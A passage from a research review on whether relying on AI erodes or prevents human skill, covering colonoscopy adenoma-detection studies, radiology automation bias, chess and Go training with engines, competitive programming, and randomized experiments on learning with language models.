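| Unaided, later | 22.4% (648) | 27.2% (1,045) | 36.3% (476) |
| Odds ratio, later against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

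The less experienced doctors improved while the AI was on, but they probably kept none of the improvement afterwards. The group's detection rate in the last phase still showed more than half of the gain, probably because the better performers did a larger share of the colonoscopies. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates did only 14, 17 and 25 in that phase. If all seven had repeated their own first-phase rates, the group's rate would have been 35.8 percent, almost exactly what it was.

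The odds ratio of 1.03 adjusts for these differences between doctors but not for differences between patients. In the last phase, the less experienced doctors' patients were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors tend to find more polyps in older patients and in those without the disease, so these patient differences could have masked a small decline.

### How far the two studies conflict

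For experienced doctors, the Norwegian and Polish results differ less than the studies' conclusions suggest. From a starting rate of 28.3 percent, the Norwegian confidence interval covers everything between a fall to 23 percent and a rise to 31 percent. It excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a fall of five points. A simple test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is only weak evidence that they differ.

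The Polish doctors were also tested while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors were tested after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their study could easily have missed a temporary loss, because its last phase averaged about 174 unaided colonoscopies per experienced doctor. A doctor who missed more polyps than usual in the first twenty and then recovered would look almost unchanged.

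The difference in what the studies counted may matter even more. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and critics of the software say it only helps doctors find small polyps with little potential to become cancer. The Polish detection rate fell while the Polish count of advanced adenomas stayed level, and the Norwegian rate barely moved. This is the pattern we would expect if endoscopists who use AI become less alert to tiny adenomas but stay alert to larger ones. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the studies do not conflict, and the loss is less dangerous than it appears from the Polish headline figure.

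The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. They found that those early in their careers often responded to every alert, while most of those late in their careers found the alerts distracting and stopped using the software. Doctors who ignore the software are unlikely to become dependent on it. But by that reasoning, the Polish doctors, who averaged nearly 28 years of experience, should not have become dependent either.

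A third study had results similar to the Norwegian one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists for three years at a single Japanese centre where half of the examination units had the software. In colonoscopies without the software, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent kept improving, and the others stayed level. Over three years, doctors may improve for reasons unrelated to AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the team included developers of the software. It also mistakenly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 in that study were experienced.

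The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that doctors at the Japanese centre found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the software as with it, and also found more large adenomas without it. The letter suggests that boxes around trivial growths may distract doctors from dangerous ones. But an invasive cancer is usually much harder to overlook than a small polyp, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of patients despite the researchers' efforts to match them. If so, the study's reassuring result about unaided skill is also less reliable.

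### Trainees who learn with AI

Orzeszko and colleagues compared six new endoscopists at one Polish centre and found that those who had trained with AI that draws boxes around polyps were better at finding polyps without it. The result is contrary to the concern that trainees who always see the boxes might never learn to find polyps alone. Three of the doctors had trained with the software and three without it, and each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did without AI after training, the AI-trained doctors found an adenoma in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss, in more patients (12.5 percent against 7.1 percent).

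Orzeszko and colleagues think the trainees learned to inspect the bowel more thoroughly because of frequent alerts, including false ones. The AI-trained doctors did spend about a minute longer on inspection, but the times were missing for 38 percent of colonoscopies.

The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, makes the result look more certain than it is. It was calculated by comparing 6,000 patients, but the question is how training affected the doctors, and there were only three in each group. The doctors were not randomly assigned and may have had different mentors. In earlier research, trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent. If new doctors typically differ from the average by about five points, two groups of three will often differ by four points or more by chance.

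Studies in other fields also have trainees learn with AI and then work without it:

- *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to assess breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, against 54 for those with an expert teacher and 38 for those who studied alone.
- In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised robot-assisted stitching of kidney wounds. Those who had seen an expert's movements displayed as a guide still did better when the guide was off.

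These results are encouraging for the use of AI in teaching, but the courses were short. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, dental students trained with AI for one hour and took the test without it the next day. Such studies cannot rule out never-skilling after years of work with AI.

Trainees might also absorb an AI's mistakes and come to regard them as correct, which Greengrass describes as "mis-skilling". An overall detection rate would not reveal this, so researchers would have to test trainees on cases the AI gets wrong.

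### Errors while the AI is switched on

Much of the evidence people cite for deskilling in medicine concerns mistakes doctors make while using AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) distinguishes these mistakes from deskilling. In one experiment the review covers, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

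In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined the same mammograms with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. The readers could still find most of these cancers on their own but failed to use that ability when the AI was on, which is automation bias rather than deskilling.

The first experiment gives some support for maintaining skills, because very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as beginners. But even they followed it more than half the time. The AI's suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than a product in clinical use would have, so the size of the effect in a real clinic is uncertain.

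Training in using AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given deliberately flawed advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the course helped.

Sánchez found only one study of how doctors perform once the AI is off, the Polish colonoscopy study. The review does not aim to be exhaustive, and it omits the Norwegian and Japanese results, which appeared before its searches ended in August 2026. It therefore gives a more one-sided picture of deskilling than the evidence supports. There is very little evidence outside colonoscopy. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* examines how well three senior radiologists detect small growths in the lungs once they stop using AI, but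 three people are too few to show how doctors in general respond. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in ultrasound.

### A trial that could settle the question

Experienced endoscopists may find fewer small adenomas without AI during a period when they often use it. No study has shown that they find fewer of the dangerous ones, or that the effect lasts after they stop using AI. For trainees, the small studies so far suggest that learning with AI can help later unaided work, but they cannot rule out harm from relying on it for years.

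Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without, in random order. This design needs fewer doctors than a trial with separate groups, but if AI changes a doctor's habits, the change may carry over into the period without it. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning centres to use no AI, to use it on alternate days, or to use it every day except for occasional test days. They would measure unaided detection in all three groups before the AI was introduced, several times while it was in use, and in successive blocks of about 20 colonoscopies per doctor after it was removed.

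The centres with no AI would show any effect of season or of changes in the patients. Comparing the other two groups would show whether regular unaided work protects doctors' skill. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor belonged to could also watch the recordings and count the polyps that appeared on screen but that the doctor missed. This would distinguish doctors who had stopped recognising polyps from those who had stopped exposing the whole lining.

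Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 percent, researchers would need about 810 unaided colonoscopies in each group, and about 3,400 to detect a fall half that size. They would actually need several times more, because results from the same doctor or centre tend to be similar. That is still feasible, since the trial at US veterans' facilities covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

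Studying trainees would require a separate trial, with random assignment from their first day and tests without AI for some years after they qualified. If new doctors typically differ by about five points, detecting a five-point effect would take nearly 20 trainees in each group, compared with three in the Polish study. In either trial, some patients would have a colonoscopy without AI, and doctors might miss an adenoma as a result. However, the Polish researchers regarded colonoscopy both with and without AI as routine care, and ethics committees may accept such trials only while both remain routine.

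## Chess and Go players who train with stronger machines

Chess players have had strong computers to consult for decades, and a player who declines to use one puts nobody's health at risk. The best machines are now far stronger than the best people. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) gives the chess program Stockfish an Elo rating of 3,641. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player in history, peaked at 2,882. At those ratings, Carlsen could expect to score about 12 points in 1,000 games against Stockfish, counting a draw as half a point.

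People can improve at a skill even when a machine does it better. Chess players who got access to chess computers improved, and professional Go players chose better opening moves after AI overtook them in 2016.

### Why human skill survived

Organisers of ordinary tournaments ban these programs, which players call engines, so anyone who has not learned to find good moves herself will lose. The engineer with the failing service is not tested in this way, because her employer sees only what she and the AI produce together.

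Some chess tournaments allow engines. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in conventional chess, in "centaur" chess, where a person and an engine play as a team, and in engine tournaments. It found that adopting AI made the players' traditional competitive skills obsolete. Human chess skill therefore probably survives in large part because conventional chess bans engines.

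A chess engine can also help a player while leaving every move to her, either by playing against her or by reviewing her finished games. By contrast, an AI that diagnoses a fault does the engineer's part of the work for her.

People also value chess skill for its own sake. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence no substitute for real learning* says that people still aspire to become grandmasters even though computers beat the best human players, but it expresses less confidence that new programmers will go through the frustrating repetition their predecessors learned from.

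The ban on engine help during games only works if it is enforced. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) describes a 13-year-old Go professional who used an AI program against a leading player in an online tournament and confessed two months later. In the same year, the website Chess.com was closing more than 500 accounts a day for cheating with engines. *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that chess handles cheating better than Go because chess sites automatically detect cheats and punish them. The post gives a first-hand account of teachers at Chinese Go schools letting students cheat in online practice games.

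### Computers as opponents

Before chess computers, players needed another person of suitable strength to practise against. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied how access to chess computers affected players' performance, using 1.6 million tournament games played by more than 50,000 people between 1970 and 2000. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but reached the Soviet Union only after the Iron Curtain fell in 1989. Western European players improved from 1977, and players in the Soviet Union and its successor states began to catch up from 1989. *When the Scaffold Stays On* puts the effect at roughly 11 Elo points a year. A gain of 11 points raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 to 51.6 percent.

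Much else changed in both regions over those years, so the details of who improved are better evidence than the overall trend. Early chess computers were more useful opponents for a human playing white, and players improved more with white than with black. Only players weaker than the computers then on sale improved. Those with few chess events nearby, who presumably had few people to practise with, gained more than others. A general rise in enthusiasm for chess would not easily explain all these patterns.

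However, Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to chess computers were less successful at exploiting their human opponents' blunders. Computers do not lose concentration and make gross mistakes, as people sometimes do. The finding should worry anyone who trains overseers, whose main job is to notice mistakes. An engineer who practises mostly on AI work that is nearly always right may get better at programming without getting better at spotting the rare error, so her practice material probably needs to contain plenty of mistakes.

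### Help at the press of a button

Modern engines can also show a player which move to make. In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani tested on-demand access, where the user decides when to ask the AI for help, with 216 chess club members. Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026) reports that all of the players had trained for at least a year and about half were 18 or younger. For 12 weeks, alongside their usual coaching, the players had training games against an engine set to their level. They received $10 for taking part and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

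*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's web page, describes an experiment that randomly assigned players to two groups. In both groups, the program alerted players when a position contained an important opportunity, without revealing the move. After a player moved, the program either confirmed that she had found the best move or showed her the one she had missed and explained why it mattered. The only difference was that one group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time, along with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

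Players with the button improved by 30 percent over the 12 weeks, and players without it improved by 64 percent. Poulidis describes these figures as improvements in performance in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, and adds that the group with the button did substantially worse when tested without AI. Neither his article nor the Knowledge at Wharton account defines the score behind the percentages, so they cannot be converted into rating points. The difference between the groups persisted when the researchers retested the players some weeks after the training.

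During the training games, the players with the button did better at first because they could play the engine's moves, but the others caught up as they learned. Poulidis attributes the harm to asking for help in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Asking about positions that were trivial or far too hard made little difference to what a player learned. If the same is true of software, the engineer should work alone on faults she has a fair chance of solving, and loses little by asking the AI about the rest immediately.

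Players with the button also completed 24 percent fewer training games, and many said that using it made training less rewarding. If learning were proportional to the number of games, playing fewer games alone would have cut a gain of 64 percent to about 49 percent. The rest of the fall, to 30 percent, would have to come from something that happened within the games. This rough split suggests that the button reduced both the amount and the quality of practice.

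The players knew that they were relying too much on the tips. One told the researchers that using the button "won't win me games against humans later on". Their requests still rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last, or one every three or four moves. When asked what kind of training they would like in future, 40 percent of the group chose no tips at all, the most popular answer. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to avoid the temptation to ask.

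Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment still lost from having the button, though less than other players did. Stronger players did not lose less than weaker ones. The engineer who plans to work alone for an hour relies on the same self-control, and her experience may not help her keep to the plan.

The experiment does not show that learners should refuse all help from AI. Both groups received the alerts, so it cannot show how well players would have done without them. Even the group with the button improved more than club members outside the study, but the participants also practised more and may have been keener to begin with. Hamsa Bastani suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint, or limiting how many they can request, but the experiment tested neither.

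### Feedback after the game

Players who consult an engine only after a game still have to find their own moves while playing. On the chess website Lichess, anyone can use the Stockfish engine for free to see how good each move in a game was and what would have been better. Riedl and Bogert studied about 403,000 games that some 52,000 people played against computers. They chose these games because Lichess shows whether someone has analysed a game but not who, and when one side is a computer, the human player almost certainly requested the analysis.

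Most players never used the feature. Those who did had a 21 percent chance of analysing a win and an 11 percent chance of analysing a loss. Stronger players were more willing to analyse their losses. At first sight, analysing losses seemed the right choice, because each analysed loss was associated with a rise of 0.05 points in later accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, and each analysed win with a fall of the same size.

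But players who study their defeats probably also work hard at chess in other ways, and might have improved just as much without the engine. Riedl and Bogert tried to remove the effect of motivation statistically, using differences in whether a player had already discovered the feature and in how many games other people analysed on the same day. The average benefit then disappeared for both losses and wins.

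An earlier abstract of Riedl and Bogert's research, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, still concluded that feedback on failures improves later performance. The result therefore depends heavily on the correction, which is open to question because keen players may also discover the feature sooner. It is safer to conclude that simply comparing people who seek AI feedback with people who don't can make the AI look more useful than it is. The chess-club experiment avoids this problem because it randomly assigned who had the button.

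Without the correction for motivation, stronger players appeared to gain about three-quarters more from each analysed game than weaker players did, which would widen the gap between them. Gaessler and Piezunka found that early chess computers narrowed that gap. The results may differ because players used the machines differently: playing against a computer makes everyone think, while a list of mistakes helps only the players who study it.

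Lichess players also came to play more alike. Riedl and Bogert studied 42 updates to the site and found that the variety of openings fell after updates to the analysis feature and rose after the others. They sorted the updates by whether the release notes contained the word "analysis", which is a crude method. The result is plausible, though, because players who take advice from the same engine are likely to converge on the openings it rates highest.

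### Better moves in Go

Go professionals had no stronger machine to learn from until DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading player Lee Sedol in March 2016. Shin and colleagues examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. They used the program Leela Zero to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. On average, the chance of winning was 3.5 percentage points lower after the professional's move.

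AlphaGo's victory did very little to improve professional play. DeepMind released moves from AlphaGo's games but not the program itself, and professionals argued about why it had played as it did. They improved after October 2017, when Leela Zero and similar free programs appeared. These let players enter any position and see which moves the AI was considering, how likely each was to win and how the game might continue. Professionals then played the first 50 moves markedly better, but Shin and colleagues saw no change between moves 51 and 140, where professionals had the most room for improvement.

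Professional players doing military service provide a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and these players spent most of that time on base, with little opportunity to study with AI. Their opening moves did not improve. After October 2017, players with access to AI reduced their average loss per move by 0.28 percentage points relative to the conscripts (95 percent confidence interval about 0.09 to 0.46). Between AlphaGo's victory and that date, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

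Military service itself does not seem to be the explanation, because professionals who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, did not clearly fall behind. But conscripts also had less contact with other professionals, so some of the benefit may have come from discussing the new moves with colleagues rather than from studying with the AI.

Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned once they could see the AI's reasoning and not just its moves. Memorisation could also explain the results. Every game starts from an empty board, so similar early positions recur, and a player can look up the program's moves for them at home. Later positions vary far more. The free programs also made memorising easier, since players no longer had to rely on the few games DeepMind had released. And because an AI is used to score the moves, a copied move scores well whether or not the player knows why it is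 good.

In the discussion of *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, one participant says that players have improved only before move 60, and sees no evidence that they understand the copied moves well enough to play as well afterwards. According to another comment, a move can seem obvious once the engine has shown it, even though the player would be no more likely to find it next time. But the improvement may be confined to the opening because that is where people can most easily use what they learn from AI.

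If understanding is a set of abilities, as Hills argues, researchers could test for it. They could have an opponent leave the familiar sequence early with a slightly inferior move, and see whether the professional finds the right reply in a position she has never studied. A player who had only memorised the sequence should do no better than professionals did before 2016.

However, Go professionals' middle-game play did not get worse. They seem to have kept their existing skills through at least the first few years of studying with AI, although their better openings are weak evidence of deeper understanding.

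### Programming contests that ban AI

Competitive programming is closer to the engineer's work than board games are, and its most prestigious contests also ban AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On*, by Song Yao, follows 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Programmers use the website to practise on set problems and enter rated contests, and nobody monitors whether they use AI. Some of the users in the study also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, where finalists normally compete in person, under supervision and without AI.

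Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao infers it from three habits: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved problem, and resubmitting less often within 30 minutes of a failure. The idea is that AI-written code often works the first time, and when it fails, a user who did not write it cannot quickly fix it.

Among users who had not reached either final, those with a stronger pattern improved less. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300. Among finalists, there was no clear relationship. In the university contest, Yao looked separately at finalists who had entered their first rated contest after the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared in June 2021. In this group, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with slightly better team results.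 Compared with finalists who had started before 2019, a shift of one standard deviation was associated with about 0.16 extra problems, on an average of 4.8.

Yao's explanation is that people who let AI do the exercises do not learn enough to pass the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI. On this account, those who do qualify have used AI to support their own practice, perhaps by asking for hints or explanations. This would explain all three results, but the one about newer finalists comes from only 67 people and weakens when the analysis includes less active users.

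The three habits may not indicate AI use at all. Good programmers might also solve more problems at the first attempt, although higher-rated users did not show the pattern more strongly before AI was available. The timing fits AI use less well, since established users did not change their habits when ChatGPT came out, and people who had started between 2019 and mid-2021 looked the same as later starters at the same stage of their careers. Newcomers also differed most from established users on fairly hard problems, not on the easy ones that AI could solve most reliably. A gradual change in how people practise might explain much of this without AI.

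Codeforces ratings are not a reliable measure of unaided skill either, because the site had no rule against using AI in contests until September 2024 and does not enforce that rule. In experiments that assign people to work with or without a language model, researchers don't have to guess who used one.

Even if Yao is right, a contest without AI might only reveal who has kept practising, or it might make people practise because they know it is coming. His data don't show which is true, and this matters to an employer thinking of testing its engineers without AI. If the test only reveals who has practised, it would show the employer who can still check an AI's code, but would not increase their number. The chess-club members give some reason to doubt that an upcoming contest makes people practise, because they could expect to face human opponents without help and still pressed the button more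 every month. An employer that wants its engineers to keep their skills may also have to limit the help they can get while they practise.

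## What asking a language model does to later unaided work

A programmer who produces good code with an AI may understand it well or may just be passing on what the AI wrote. To measure how much people learn while working with a language model, researchers randomly choose who can use one during a period of practice, then test everyone without it. The two groups should have started out alike, so a difference in their test results comes from access to the AI or from luck. The chess-club experiment had a similar design.

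Researchers usually randomize only part of what happens in these experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes experiments that randomly assign the kind of help people get, such as answers or hints, from those that randomly assign access and let people use it as they like. Experiments that assign only access can show its average effect, but not why some users learned more than others. As on Lichess, more eager learners may use the AI differently.

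Most of these experiments give people something to learn, so they are better evidence about never-skilling (failing to acquire a skill) than about deskilling (losing one). A lower score in the AI group does not necessarily mean that anyone lost a skill.

### Practice with the answers available

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the chess-club experiment, reports a study of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics without AI, and the others used one of two versions of GPT-4. One version behaved like ordinary ChatGPT and would solve a problem on request. The other gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. Practice grades were 48 percent higher with the ordinary version than without AI, and 127 percent higher with the hints. On a later exam without AI, students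 who had used the ordinary version scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had received hints showed no detectable loss.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, estimate a moderate loss of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from 50th to about 58th place in a class of a hundred. Practice grades were a very poor guide to this loss because they rose in both AI groups.

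Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment closer to the engineer's work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Half the participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took, without AI, a quiz on the library.

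The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports averages of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the other group, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group finished only slightly sooner, and that difference could be chance. Some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

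The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which matter most for oversight. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more about this because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. But the study was not planned to compare types of question, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

The researchers also had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot study, about a third of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and in the next about a quarter did so despite an explicit warning. For the main study they used a different recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens. An employer who asked engineers to practise unaided might also need a way to check that they did.

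### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three online experiments of about 15 minutes each. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension, and those in the AI group could get the correct answer from GPT-5 by typing one word. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

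| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, AI group and control group | Skipped, AI group and control group | Difference in solving (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second experiment they screened everyone before the AI was available, and the effect was less than half as large, about one fewer solved problem for every six people. The difference in skipping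 could be due to chance.

Some participants may simply have been annoyed at losing the AI. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving the control group a panel of worked solutions and then taking it away too. But the control group had already seen these solutions, so they lost much less than the AI group did. Any effect of annoyance might be gone by the next day, but the researchers didn't test anyone later.

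### Which ways of asking do harm

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted 24 of those programmers into six styles of use. Programmers without AI averaged about 67 percent on the quiz.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
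| Repeatedly had the AI find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33 percent, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69 percent, about the same as people who had no AI. One suggestion was that the engineer could read the AI's diagnosis first and then work out why it is correct. The two people in the bottom row did something like this and had the highest scores, but two people are very few to base a habit on.

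The programmers chose these styles themselves, and Liu and colleagues' second experiment suggests how misleading such comparisons can be. Among people with access to AI, the 61 percent who said they had mainly used it to get answers later solved 65 percent of the unaided problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent. But those who said they had not used the AI solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the control group, which had no AI.

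Nearly all of these non-users had worked unaided throughout, just like the control group, so the AI can hardly explain why they scored 12 points higher. People who choose not to use an AI are probably already better at fractions or more determined. The same sort of difference may partly explain the gap between people who asked for answers and the control group, which was also 12 points. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems and could have missed considerable differences between them.

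Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to change how often people asked for help by varying its price. They had 124 adults solve logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Participants were randomly assigned no help, cheap help or more expensive help. The help came from a simulated assistant, not a language model, which revealed the correct position of one object per request. People with cheap help asked about twice as often as people with more expensive help, though even this difference was statistically weak. When help was removed, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none and 87 for those who had had more expensive help.

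Wu and colleagues also measured the share of time each person worked alone before first asking for help. People with a larger share improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. Each extra minute alone in the 20-minute session was associated with about 1.5 percent better accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers afterwards. This gives some support to an engineer who plans to try for an hour before asking, but the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, and patient people may both wait longer and learn more.

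What people say to the AI may also matter. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people play Connect Four and Othello positions with advice from GPT-5.5 and then similar positions alone. Those who explained their own thinking to the AI tended to play better afterwards (correlation 0.36), and those who asked it for solutions tended to play worse (correlation −0.22). Here too, people chose how to use the AI, so the correlations don't show that their behavior caused the difference.

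Experiments that randomly assign the kind of help, like those with the Turkish students and the chess players, give firmer evidence that ready answers hinder learning. Fan also describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy. When an AI assessed their attempts and advised them, they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

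However, making people do more of the thinking does not always help. In another trial that Fan describes, students who received only reflection questions from an AI often did nothing with them, while those who received direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work. A beginner may not know enough to use a hint.

### Experiments in which AI users learned more

Contractor and Reyes asked 211 American undergraduates to spend up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay on it. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT or any other AI, and the rest could use only sources such as web search. Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards. A week later, when no one could use AI, they were still 5.1 points (0.27 standard deviations) ahead and also wrote clearer and more relevant essays.

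Some of the first result may be due to cheating, since students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most a third of it. They also found that a week later, the estimated gain in test scores was 0.29 standard deviations for students who used the AI to explain things and 0.19 for students who mainly had it do the work, though the smaller gain could be chance. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small, and the students chose how to use the AI. These results give no sign that students who delegated the work learned less than students without AI.

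Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested the effect of delaying AI help. They gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test. One group had only the text, another could also use an AI tutor from the start, and a third had to read for ten minutes before the tutor became available. Students with the tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Those who had to wait scored only 0.13 standard deviations higher than the text-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that reading first would work best.

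The difference between immediate and delayed access has a p-value of 0.066, so it is suggestive at most. Fischer and colleagues think the delay stopped students from clearing up confusion as it arose. Students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. They had not been allowed to take notes, so they may also have forgotten some of their questions. Students with immediate access still read for nearly six minutes on average before asking their first question.

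Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that customer-support agents resolved about 15 percent more issues on average when an AI suggested replies. When the AI went down, the agents were still faster than they had been before using it, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions. The company introduced the tool gradually, without random assignment, so the comparison is less secure than a randomised trial, but it covers ordinary work over a much longer period than an hour in a laboratory.

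The table gives the main randomised comparisons in standard deviations, with people who had no AI as the baseline.

| Study | What people practised | Unaided test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Programming with a new library | Same session | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | Same session | −0.20 |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary version | School mathematics | Later exam | −0.19 |
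| Contractor and Reyes | A new topic and an essay | One week later | +0.27 |
| Fischer and colleagues, immediate access | An economics text | Same session | +0.34 |

AI harmed learning when people were practising how to solve problems, and helped when they were mostly learning facts and concepts from texts. This makes sense if an AI can tell people facts but they have to practise a skill themselves to acquire it. Participants also had different goals. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could, while students in both experiments where AI helped could earn more by doing well on the test. An engineer repairing a service, much like the programmers, is trying to finish quickly.

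The pattern has exceptions. Fan reports an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 students studied either with a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. Contractor and Reyes pooled their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but many of those experiments used specially designed tutors or had teachers guide the students.

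Contractor and Reyes also point out that everyone in their experiment spent about the same time learning. Outside the laboratory, people often use AI to save time. Fan cites records of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, where students spent less time on problems AI could solve once ChatGPT appeared. Their results got worse on supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones. If the AI finds the fault in five minutes, the engineer may learn more per minute than she would have in the hour of searching alone, but less in total.

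### Effort, persistence and self-knowledge

People who get the answer from an AI do less of the work that would have taught them something. AI systems may also make it hard to ask for only a little help. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), language models followed a simulated student's reasoning and decided when to step in. They stepped in on 90 percent of problems, on average after seeing less than a fifth of the reasoning. On a set of brain teasers, human teachers waited longer and were more likely to give a hint than a complete solution.

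Liu and colleagues emphasise persistence, suggesting that people who get used to answers within seconds find ordinary effort more tiring by comparison and so give up sooner. Judging by their figures, giving up explains at most about half of the harm. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 17 percentage points fewer problems than the control group but skipped only 9 points more. Even if they had solved all of those extra skipped problems, they would still have been 8 points behind. The proportions are similar in the other two experiments. The rest of the gap comes from problems that people tried and got wrong, perhaps because they had practised less or were not trying as hard.

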